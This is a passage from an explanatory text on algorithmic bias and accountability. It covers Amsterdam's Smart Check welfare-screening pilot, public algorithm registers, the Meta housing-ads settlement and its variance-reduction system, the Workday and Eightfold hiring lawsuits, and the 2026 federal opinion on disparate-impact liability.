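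The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which was probably the weakest part of the design. The investigations covered people whom staff had already found suspicious, and staff labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices as well as the signs of a faulty application.

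### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The table shows four ways to compare the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
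| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

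The third measure matters more to an applicant who has done nothing wrong, and it showed a 70% gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people. The two measures differ because investigators had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data as worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some wrong flags were counted as correct and the true gap was larger. The fourth measure showed bias in the opposite direction. Like the rental score described earlier, Smart Check could not satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.

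### How reweighting works

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it couldn't remove the bias, so it tried reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. A common formula gives every person in group g with outcome y the weight

w = (n_g × n_y) / (n × n_gy)

Here n is the number of cases, n_g the number in the group, n_y the number with the outcome, and n_gy the number in the group with the outcome. Suppose a city has 200 past cases, half of them Western and half non-Western.

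| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no error | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, error found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no error | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, errors are equally common in both groups. This affects the model even though nationality isn't one of its inputs. Suppose that 80 of the non-Western people and 20 of the Western people have lived at many addresses, and that within each group the number of addresses is unrelated to errors. Without weights, 56% of the people with many addresses have an error and 44% of the others do, so the model learns to treat many addresses as a sign of error, in effect using them as a proxy for nationality. With the weights, both figures are 50%, so addresses no longer help the model predict errors.

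Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. On the earlier applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the city had corrected only for nationality, so the gap between men and women remained. Lighthouse also found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting made this worse. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

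### Who reviewed the project

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check. The city also assessed Smart Check's effects on privacy and human rights, as EU law will require some users of high-risk AI to do.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed the model. Its members first heard about it in autumn 2021 and persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. After two more meetings they still objected to the whole idea. In March 2022, before the city had any test results, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable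 input" on the algorithm but doesn't mention its call to stop the project.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected in early 2023, warning that a model corrected for nationality might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain districts, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The invented CV screener that did badly only with women over 40 had this kind of bias. Amsterdam's elected council heard of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the trial. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

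### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had built it to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more. Its flags were about as likely to be right as before, and the bias had reversed. The table shows which groups each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Corrected model before the pilot | Corrected model in the pilot |
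|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost no difference | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Some members of the team wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the elected council he had decided to stop. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

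### Why the correction did not last

According to Lighthouse, the model flagged too many people because more than half the cases it learned from had something wrong, so it scored ordinary applicants too high. A higher threshold would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

One possibility is that the new applicants differed from the old ones. Reweighting balances a particular dataset, and the balance can disappear when the model is used on different people. Suppose a corrected model flags everyone who has applied for benefits before. In the old data, that includes 15 of every 100 blameless applicants in both the Dutch and non-Dutch groups, so the model looks fair. If the next summer's figures are 20 for Dutch applicants and 10 for non-Dutch applicants, the same model wrongly flags Dutch applicants at twice the rate. This risk was high in Amsterdam because the city had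 trained the model on people whom staff already suspected and then used it on everyone who applied.

Chance may also have affected the results. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the women's rate would have been about 22% higher, but a model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been more conclusive, but one summer of applications was a small sample for judging several groups at once. That is a reason for a longer trial, though each extra month would have exposed more people to a model that already looked unfair.

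### Bias among the caseworkers

Unlike most organisations that replace staff with software, Amsterdam first measured how biased its staff were. It found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch people more often than others. Like the tests of the model, this result is weakened by its reliance on other city employees to decide which flags were wrong. If those employees judged foreigners more harshly, the caseworkers' record on foreigners would look better than it was.

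The pilot's errors were biased in the same direction as the caseworkers'. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the usual screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months and couldn't tell which was worse. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to a process it knew was biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this part of the decision difficult and called it "a bit like no decision".

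As early as October 2020, the City of Amsterdam (2020) wrote a letter answering its council's questions about how it prevented bias when staff handled welfare applications. After the pilot, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times. A model is fairly easy to test for bias, because staff can run it on thousands of old cases in an afternoon. Testing caseworkers takes more effort. The city could, for example, give several of them the same applications with different names, and it has had good reason to do such testing whether or not it ever uses AI.

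### Did oversight work?

Smart Check was arguably a success for oversight. The city decided beforehand that the model had to be fair and better than caseworkers, tested it on real applicants, and ended the project when it met neither condition. Other authorities had done far less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

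De Zwart thinks the city used every tool that experts recommend on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, officials can't predict what an individual will do from data about other people's past behaviour, and shouldn't treat people as suspects on that basis. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Amnesty International also opposes using AI for such decisions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for government ministries, would allow profiling welfare recipients only under strict conditions.

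The Participation Council's figure of 3% gives this argument some support. When fraud is so rare, even a fairly accurate model would flag more honest applicants than fraudulent ones. But caseworkers face the same difficulty, and most of their investigations find nothing either. The objection therefore applies to any system that investigates people on suspicion. A city that accepted it would have to choose whom to investigate at random, investigate far fewer people, or put its effort into helping applicants fill in the forms correctly.

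The first view is right about the pilot, which probably prevented much harm. It is less convincing about the earlier reviews. Three bodies approved a model that then failed, and the Participation Council, which told the city to stop, had no power to force it to. The city abolished that council in 2024, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and its successor is also advisory. But Smart Check's failure is weak evidence that no such model can be fair, because another team could avoid its specific faults, such as those in its training data and threshold. Whether the city should score applicants at all was a political question, and the elected city council should have debated it in 2019, before anyone had spent money on a model.

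### Public registers of algorithms

Residents can't debate a system they have never heard of. The Dutch government opened a public Algorithm Register in 2022, partly in response to demands from parliament. According to the register's *Dashboard* (2026), it held 1,450 descriptions by June 2026, up from 675 at the start of 2025, and 513 organisations had joined, though many had not yet published anything. Only 41 entries covered high-risk AI systems. Amsterdam had published 69 entries. Many towns had published none, and a reader can't tell whether they use no algorithms or haven't reported them.

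Registration is voluntary. In September 2025 the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) told parliament that it did not want to make registration compulsory for now, because other measures were already encouraging public bodies to register. The ministry asked the government's audit service to check how good and how complete the entries were.

Smart Check's entry shows why someone needs to check the Algorithm Register. In the entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city marks the model as out of use but still claims, in text last changed in September 2025, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The entry doesn't mention that the pilot contradicted both claims. Another city considering a similar model could read it and conclude that Amsterdam's had worked.

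New York City does require its agencies to report, under Local Law 35, the algorithmic tools that help them make decisions with a material effect on the public. They must do so every year. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools reported by 19 of the 58 participating agencies for 2025, up from 55 tools a year earlier. The total isn't comparable with the Dutch one, since the Dutch register also accepts minor tools such as software that blacks out names in documents.

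The New York entries can be quite detailed. One describes a model that predicts which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe abuse, so that a quality team can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year. The entry lists the records the model uses and the number of cases in its training data. It gives no error rates for families of different races or incomes, so readers can't tell from it whether the model is fair.

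Agencies also decide for themselves which tools to report. At a hearing in 2024, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why the Department of Buildings had listed no tools, even though state auditors had identified one it used to find façade defects. Alex Foard of the technology office replied that agencies certify their own compliance and "we accept that certification", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). The department again reported no tools for 2025. The façade tool may fall outside the law's definition, but no independent body is responsible for deciding whether it does.

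The State Comptroller, whose office also criticised the city's enforcement of its hiring law, returned to this problem in August 2026. An audit in 2023 had recommended that the city adopt a common framework for AI, identify gaps in its policies and fill them. Smart Cities Dive reported that, three years later, the city had only partly carried out each recommendation and had not finished its procedures for approving tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. The city pointed to the record number of tools in its latest report. New York State has a similar problem with its own agencies. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*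 that only 13 of about 100 state agencies reported any AI that could directly affect the public.

New York's city council has ordered the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had budgeted for six posts and announced nothing about the office's work. Six people can't test every tool, but they could compare the agencies' reports with the city's software contracts, ask about anything missing, and require bias results for the tools that affect people most. Models that agencies build themselves, as the child welfare agency did, would not appear in those contracts, so the office would also need the power to question an agency that reports nothing.

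## Lawsuits over Meta's housing advertisements and Workday's hiring software

Courts can already make a company that reports nothing hand over its records. They can also decide whether it broke the law and order it to pay or change its product. But somebody has to sue first, usually after the harm is done. The US government's case against Meta over housing advertisements ended in a settlement in 2022. A job applicant's case against Workday, which sells hiring software, began in 2023 and was still running in July 2026. No court has found that either company discriminated.

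### The case against Meta

An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, such as adults who live near Atlanta, and Meta's software decides which of them see the advertisement. In August 2018, an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint alleging that Meta's system broke the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against housing discrimination. HUD investigated and charged the company in March 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the case, and the Justice Department filed its lawsuit and a settlement on the same day in June 2022.

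According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the government objected to three practices. Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by traits such as race and sex. It offered a tool that relied partly on those traits to find users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Its delivery algorithms also relied partly on such traits to choose which people in an advertiser's audience saw the advertisement. A landlord could therefore pick a neutral audience and still reach mostly White people. Some advertisers told ProPublica they were surprised to learn that they couldn't reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

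Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, stopped offering the customer-matching tool for housing, and promised to build a system that would reduce the gaps in delivery. It also paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. The duty to change the product mattered far more than the penalty, which equaled roughly half a minute of Meta's revenue that year (about $117 billion).

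### How the system measures and reduces the gap

Meta calls the result the Variance Reduction System, which compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that sees the housing advertisement. Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and neighbourhood. Each display of an advertisement is called an "impression".

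Let e be a group's share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days, and d its share of the impressions of this advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the gaps across all groups:

V = ½ × Σ |e − d|

Variance here means the smallest share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match, not the variance of ordinary statistics. Here is an invented advertisement for a flat, before and after the system adjusts its delivery.

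| Group | Eligible share | Delivered at first | Delivered after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 18% |
| White | 40% | 54% | 47% |
| Other | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Variance | | 15% | 8% |

The adjustment happens in the auctions that Meta runs each time it has space for an advertisement on someone's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

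total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose the flat's advertisement has a bid of 5 and a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival advertisement has a total value of 0.18. If Meta predicts that a Black user has a 2% chance of clicking, the flat's advertisement has a total value of 5 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.15 and loses. If Meta predicts 4% for a White user, the total value is 0.25 and the advertisement wins, though the landlord did nothing to cause the difference.

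The system multiplies the bid by 1.5 for the Black user, which raises the value of the flat's ad to 0.20, so the ad wins. For the White user, it multiplies the bid by 0.6, which lowers the value to 0.17, so the ad loses. In practice, the software that makes these changes doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the variance, and has learned from past data which change is likely to reduce the gap.

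### Targets, results and the reviewer

The settlement left the numerical targets to be agreed later. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) reported that the two sides had agreed on them, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026. Each target is the minimum share of housing advertisements that must have a variance at or below 10% or 5%. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and its results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

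| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a slightly lower set of targets that covered every housing advertisement with at least 300 impressions.

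Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the settlement's independent reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta had to send Guidehouse figures for each advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculated the results. Guidehouse could ask for more information, and a judge would settle any dispute about what it needed. If Meta missed the targets twice in a row, the government could start a process that might end with the judge imposing a remedy. New York's hiring audits, by contrast, require no minimum result and involve no judge.

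In the 2024 report, Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly. The match mostly confirms Meta's arithmetic, because Meta supplied the totals. Guidehouse couldn't see data on individual users, so it built an artificial dataset to test the method. It found that the results could shift with the sample of users, the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy, and how certain Meta must be before it assigns someone a race. In the real data, some samples were too small and some impressions were missing, but Guidehouse calculated that these faults were too minor to change its verdict.

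The bigger weakness is that the targets allow large disparities between groups. Suppose Black users account for 8% of the eligible audience's impressions, but Meta never shows them a particular advertisement. The variance is 8%, so the advertisement passes the 10% test. It fails the 5% test, but the targets allow up to 39% of the larger advertisements to fail it. Even after adjustment, the flat advertisement in the example gives Black users 0.8 times their eligible share of impressions and White users 1.175 times theirs. The ratio is 0.68, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

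### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues identify other gaps in the terms. The measure counts impressions rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal. It also counts every advertisement equally, whatever its size. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% received about 79% of all impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the paper doesn't show that it did.

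The researchers then ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switched the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label, so they used advertisements for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They built audiences from North Carolina voter records with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. They ran 36 pairs, and each advertisement had a budget of $20 for one day.

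Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This is good evidence that the system changes delivery, since it brought the audiences for very different advertisements closer to the same racial mix. The evidence that this mix matched the eligible audience is weaker, because outsiders can't see Meta's figures for that audience. The researchers estimated them by averaging the results with the system switched on.

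With Meta's correction on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. The tests were small, but they raise a serious objection, because a family looking for a flat gains nothing if Meta achieves equality by showing the advertisement to fewer people of every race. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's method and cost less.

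In October 2023 Meta extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, which the settlement didn't require, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Imana and colleagues tested this too. When they labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. The test used only one advertisement, shown to three audiences, so it can't establish how well the system works in general. But the result is consistent with Meta trying harder where it had legal targets to meet.

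### The end of court supervision

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have announced an extension, a final assessment, or what Meta would do with the system afterwards. In December 2023 Meta promised to post the reviewer's reports on its website "on an ongoing basis", but in July 2026 the page showed no update since then. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports. The latest covers the period to August 2024, so neither page has results for about the last 22 months of supervision.

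The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the targets and the reviewer's right to data came from the settlement. Unless the parties extended it, Meta could weaken the system or switch it off without having to tell anyone.

### Mobley's claims against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and sort job applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He argued that the software disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

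The law made this difficult, because federal bans on employment discrimination apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited people for its customers, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. But she accepted that Workday might be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

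If a shop pays an outside firm to read job applications and reject most of them, the firm is doing part of the shop's hiring and has to obey the same law as the shop. A company that sells the shop a spreadsheet isn't doing any of the hiring, because the shop decides how to sort the names. Mobley alleges that Workday's product is more like the outside firm than the spreadsheet. Whether he is right depends on how much the software decides by itself, which is a question of fact.

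Judge Lin has not answered that question, because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls such a motion "a legal 'So what?'" because the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true. If the court denies the motion, the plaintiff still has to prove the allegations.

Even so, the agent ruling could matter a great deal. In earlier cases, often neither the company that built a tool nor the one that used it was held responsible. A vendor that could be liable for its product's effects has a reason to test it, and one fix can help applicants to thousands of employers. But a vendor could also be liable for how a customer set up the software. If the law goes too far in that direction, vendors may refuse to let customers change any settings, including those that would make hiring fairer.

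### The age claims and who can join

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims sue together. The collective action covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom the software did not recommend. The decision did not cover the claims about race and disability.

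Workday objected that these people had applied to different employers, for different jobs, with different qualifications. Judge Lin found that they still shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. Her certification is preliminary, so Workday can ask her to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence.

Under the federal law on age discrimination, each person has to opt in to a collective action, so the ruling mainly let the plaintiffs notify possible members. Most of them had no other way to learn that they might have a claim. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, and the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin did not consider the size of the group a reason to withhold notice.

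In July 2025 Judge Lin refused to narrow the group of applicants in the Workday case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The dispute was over applicants screened by AI tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Lin included those applicants and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had turned the tools on.

### The June 2026 ruling and the position since

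By 2026 the plaintiffs had added claims under California law and a claim about physical disability. HR Dive (2026) reported their allegation that Workday's tools used information such as medical leave and gaps in employment, which could act as proxies for disability.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed part of the complaint but let both of these claims go ahead. Workday had argued that California law shouldn't apply when its software screens people outside California for jobs outside California. She answered that Workday had allegedly taken part in the misconduct "from its California headquarters" (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). Many software companies are based in California, so applicants across the country could use the same argument against them if higher courts agree.

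Workday also asked to appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Law360 reported on 6 July that Judge Lin had refused because an appeal at this stage would not speed up the case. Two federal appeals courts, in Chicago and Atlanta, have ruled that the relevant part of the law protects only existing employees. Neither ruling binds a court in California, but Workday can raise the point again after a final judgment. If it won on that point, the certified claims would fail without any court having decided whether the software is biased.

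### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its software discriminates and says the lawsuit has no merit. Much of its defence rests on the argument that it supplies software and does not hire anyone, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*. Workday says that employers choose the requirements for each job, control how they use the tools, and make the final decisions. The software compares the qualifications in an application with those requirements. Workday says it doesn't train the tools to use or identify a person's race, age or disability. It has also stressed that the rulings so far are based on allegations.

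The last point is correct, and the argument about control may be right for many customers. If an employer tells the software to reject applicants for a nursing job who have no nursing licence, Workday is applying the employer's rule. An employer that reads every application regardless of its ranking has delegated very little to the software. Mobley's rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read that application, but a simple rule set by the employer could also have produced it.

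The argument about protected characteristics is weaker. The hospital risk score didn't use race and was still biased, and a CV contains many clues to age, such as graduation dates and the length of a career. A better test is whether older applicants do worse than equally qualified younger ones, but neither side has published the figures needed to check.

### What disclosure of evidence can reveal

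In a US lawsuit, a process called discovery lets each side demand relevant documents and data from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery can reveal much more than a published audit. New York's audits cover sex and race but not age, and often combine many employers' results. With records of individual applications, Mobley's experts could compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications for the same job. They could also examine the cutoff each employer used and how many of the rejected applications anyone had opened. Internal messages might show whether anyone at Workday had noticed a problem and what managers did about it.

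On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results in their legal work, so attorney-client privilege protected the data. Privilege doesn't normally cover the underlying facts, so experts who get enough of the raw records can run their own tests, but they can't read Workday's results.

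The ruling gives companies less reason to avoid testing if their lawyers can keep the results confidential by directing the tests. This helps applicants when a company fixes the bias it finds, but it also lets a company find a serious bias, leave it alone and keep it secret. The public may not see much of the other evidence either, since courts often let companies mark business records as confidential and many cases settle before trial.

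### The suit against Eightfold

Applicants have also tried a claim that doesn't require them to prove bias. Eightfold AI sells software that scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. On 20 January 2026, two applicants sued the company in a California state court. They claim that it collected data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sold rankings of candidates to large employers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron.

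The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers reports on people's character and reputation as well as their debts. An employer that buys such a report must tell the applicant and get permission first. The employer must also provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of the report, and the company that compiled it must investigate alleged mistakes. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold's profiles are such reports and that they received none of these protections. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software labelled people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before any person read their applications.

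In April, Eightfold asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law doesn't apply to software that analyses information people have provided for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The outcome may depend largely on where the data came from, because a tool that reads only the CV an applicant sent to the employer looks less like a credit bureau than one that adds facts from other sources.

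If the plaintiffs win, applicants would learn that a score exists and could see it, which most people rejected by software can't do now. That would make bias easier to discover. But a system could follow every rule on disclosure and correction and still give older people low scores for no good reason.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's case depends heavily on disparate impact, because nobody has shown that Workday meant to disadvantage anyone. In an executive order of April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give such claims low priority, and the federal government has been withdrawing from them since. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had supported Mobley's legal arguments a year earlier, moved to close its remaining investigations that relied on disparate impact alone.

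On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published an Office of Legal Counsel opinion for the EEOC, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The opinion concluded that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on selecting employees, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional.

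The opinion would still allow disparate-impact claims where the statistics strongly suggest hidden intent, but it interprets each step of a case in the employer's favour.

| Step | Title VII since 1991 | The Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's case | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The applicant must show from the start that the practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors or other practices |
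| The employer's defence | The practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity" | The practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose |
| The applicant's reply | The employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact | The applicant must give specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well |

Nearly all hiring tools would pass this version of the employer's defence. A score that favours applicants who resemble current staff is rational if those staff are good, even if it mostly repeats past hiring. If a similar test applied in health care, the hospital risk score would probably pass too, since it is sensible for a hospital to predict costs.

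On 30 June the EEOC rescinded documents that set out its earlier approach to disparate impact. This changes what the agency tells employers about the law but can't change Title VII.

### Does the liability encourage decisions based on race?

The opinion's central argument is that the threat of lawsuits over unequal results gives employers an incentive to discriminate by race. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer who could be sued over a gap will check its results by race and change its methods until the gap is small enough. That means making decisions because of race, which Title VII forbids. The Constitution doesn't let the government discriminate by race, so, on this argument, it can't pressure private employers into doing it either.

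The opinion's main example is a firefighters' exam. New Haven threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit if it used them, and was then sued for throwing them out. A fixed threshold increases the temptation to adjust results, because an employer whose impact ratio is 0.75 can reach 0.8 by advancing a few more people from one group, without finding out whether its test is any good.

One reply is that the law already forbids that shortcut. In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, and the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in the New Haven case after the city discarded its exam. An employer with a large racial gap in results is supposed to show that its test measures what the job needs, or find a better test. The opinion's answer is that New Haven felt pressure to discard the exam even though the court later found that the city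 had too little reason to expect to lose a lawsuit.

Defenders of disparate-impact law can also point to what Congress wrote. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school diploma and a passing test score for jobs that needed neither. The court made the claims harder to win in 1989, and in 1991 Congress reversed part of that decision and put the "business necessity" test into Title VII. "Necessity" is hard to read as "convenience". The opinion relies on the principle that courts should, where possible, interpret a law so that it doesn't conflict with the Constitution. It also quotes a Supreme Court decision from the previous week about a "tension" with "our colorblind Constitution". That was a voting case, and the opinion inserted the references to disparate impact and Title VII into the quotation.

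The sharpest disagreement is over repairs that treat everyone the same. The hospital score's makers changed its target to include health as well as cost. The new version did not use patients' race, and it missed fewer of the sickest Black patients. Supporters of disparate-impact law think the law should encourage such repairs. But according to the opinion, even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that standard, a repair's legality could depend on whether engineers made it to find sicker patients or to enrol more Black patients, and engineers who discovered the fault by comparing races would have both reasons.

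The Justice Department has a good case against treating a low ratio as proof of wrongdoing, but its remedy goes much too far for software. A developer can cause a large, avoidable gap by choosing a bad proxy, even without intending to discriminate.

### What private parties and states can still do

The executive order and the opinion bind federal agencies but not judges, who may find the opinion persuasive or ignore it. Neither document repeals any law. The table shows who can still bring a disparate-impact claim.

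| Law | Federal agencies | Private people |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs: race, sex and other traits) | Follow the opinion's narrow reading | Can sue after filing a complaint with the EEOC |
| Federal age discrimination law (jobs: age 40 and over) | Low priority under the order | Can sue, but courts disagree about job applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | Low priority under the order | Can sue, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |
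| Title VI (programmes with federal money) | HHS and the Justice Department have dropped such rules | Have not been able to sue since 2001 |
| State and local laws, such as California's | No role | Can sue in many places, as can state officials |

Losing enforcement by federal agencies matters even where private people can sue. The case against Meta began with a complaint from HUD, and a person who was never shown a housing advertisement would probably not have known to file one. Federal investigators can also demand records before they go to court, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting them. That took Mobley more than a year in his case against Workday.

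Mobley's certified claims are less threatened by the opinion because they concern age. The Constitution lets governments treat people differently by age for almost any sensible reason, so the argument about race-based decisions has little force there. The Title VII race claims are more vulnerable, so the ruling on California law may help the plaintiffs. California has its own rules on disparate impact, which no federal agency can rewrite.

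Meta faces a similar suit under the law of Washington, D.C. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta's algorithms steer advertisements for colleges by race. The 2022 settlement didn't cover college advertisements. In July 2025 a local court refused to dismiss any of the claims. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying*, explains that the group combined the city's human rights law with its consumer protection law. The group argues that Meta deceives users by saying it shows them the advertisements most relevant to them as individuals while relying on stereotypes about groups. Meta replies that it does show people what is most relevant to them, and that any differences even out across its platforms.

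Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, hopes that others will copy it. State attorneys general could do so fairly easily, because most states have a similar ban on deceptive business practices and officials can often demand documents before suing. But a company accused of deceiving its users could respond by changing only its description of the algorithm, so getting the algorithm itself changed would still depend mostly on the claim under human rights law.

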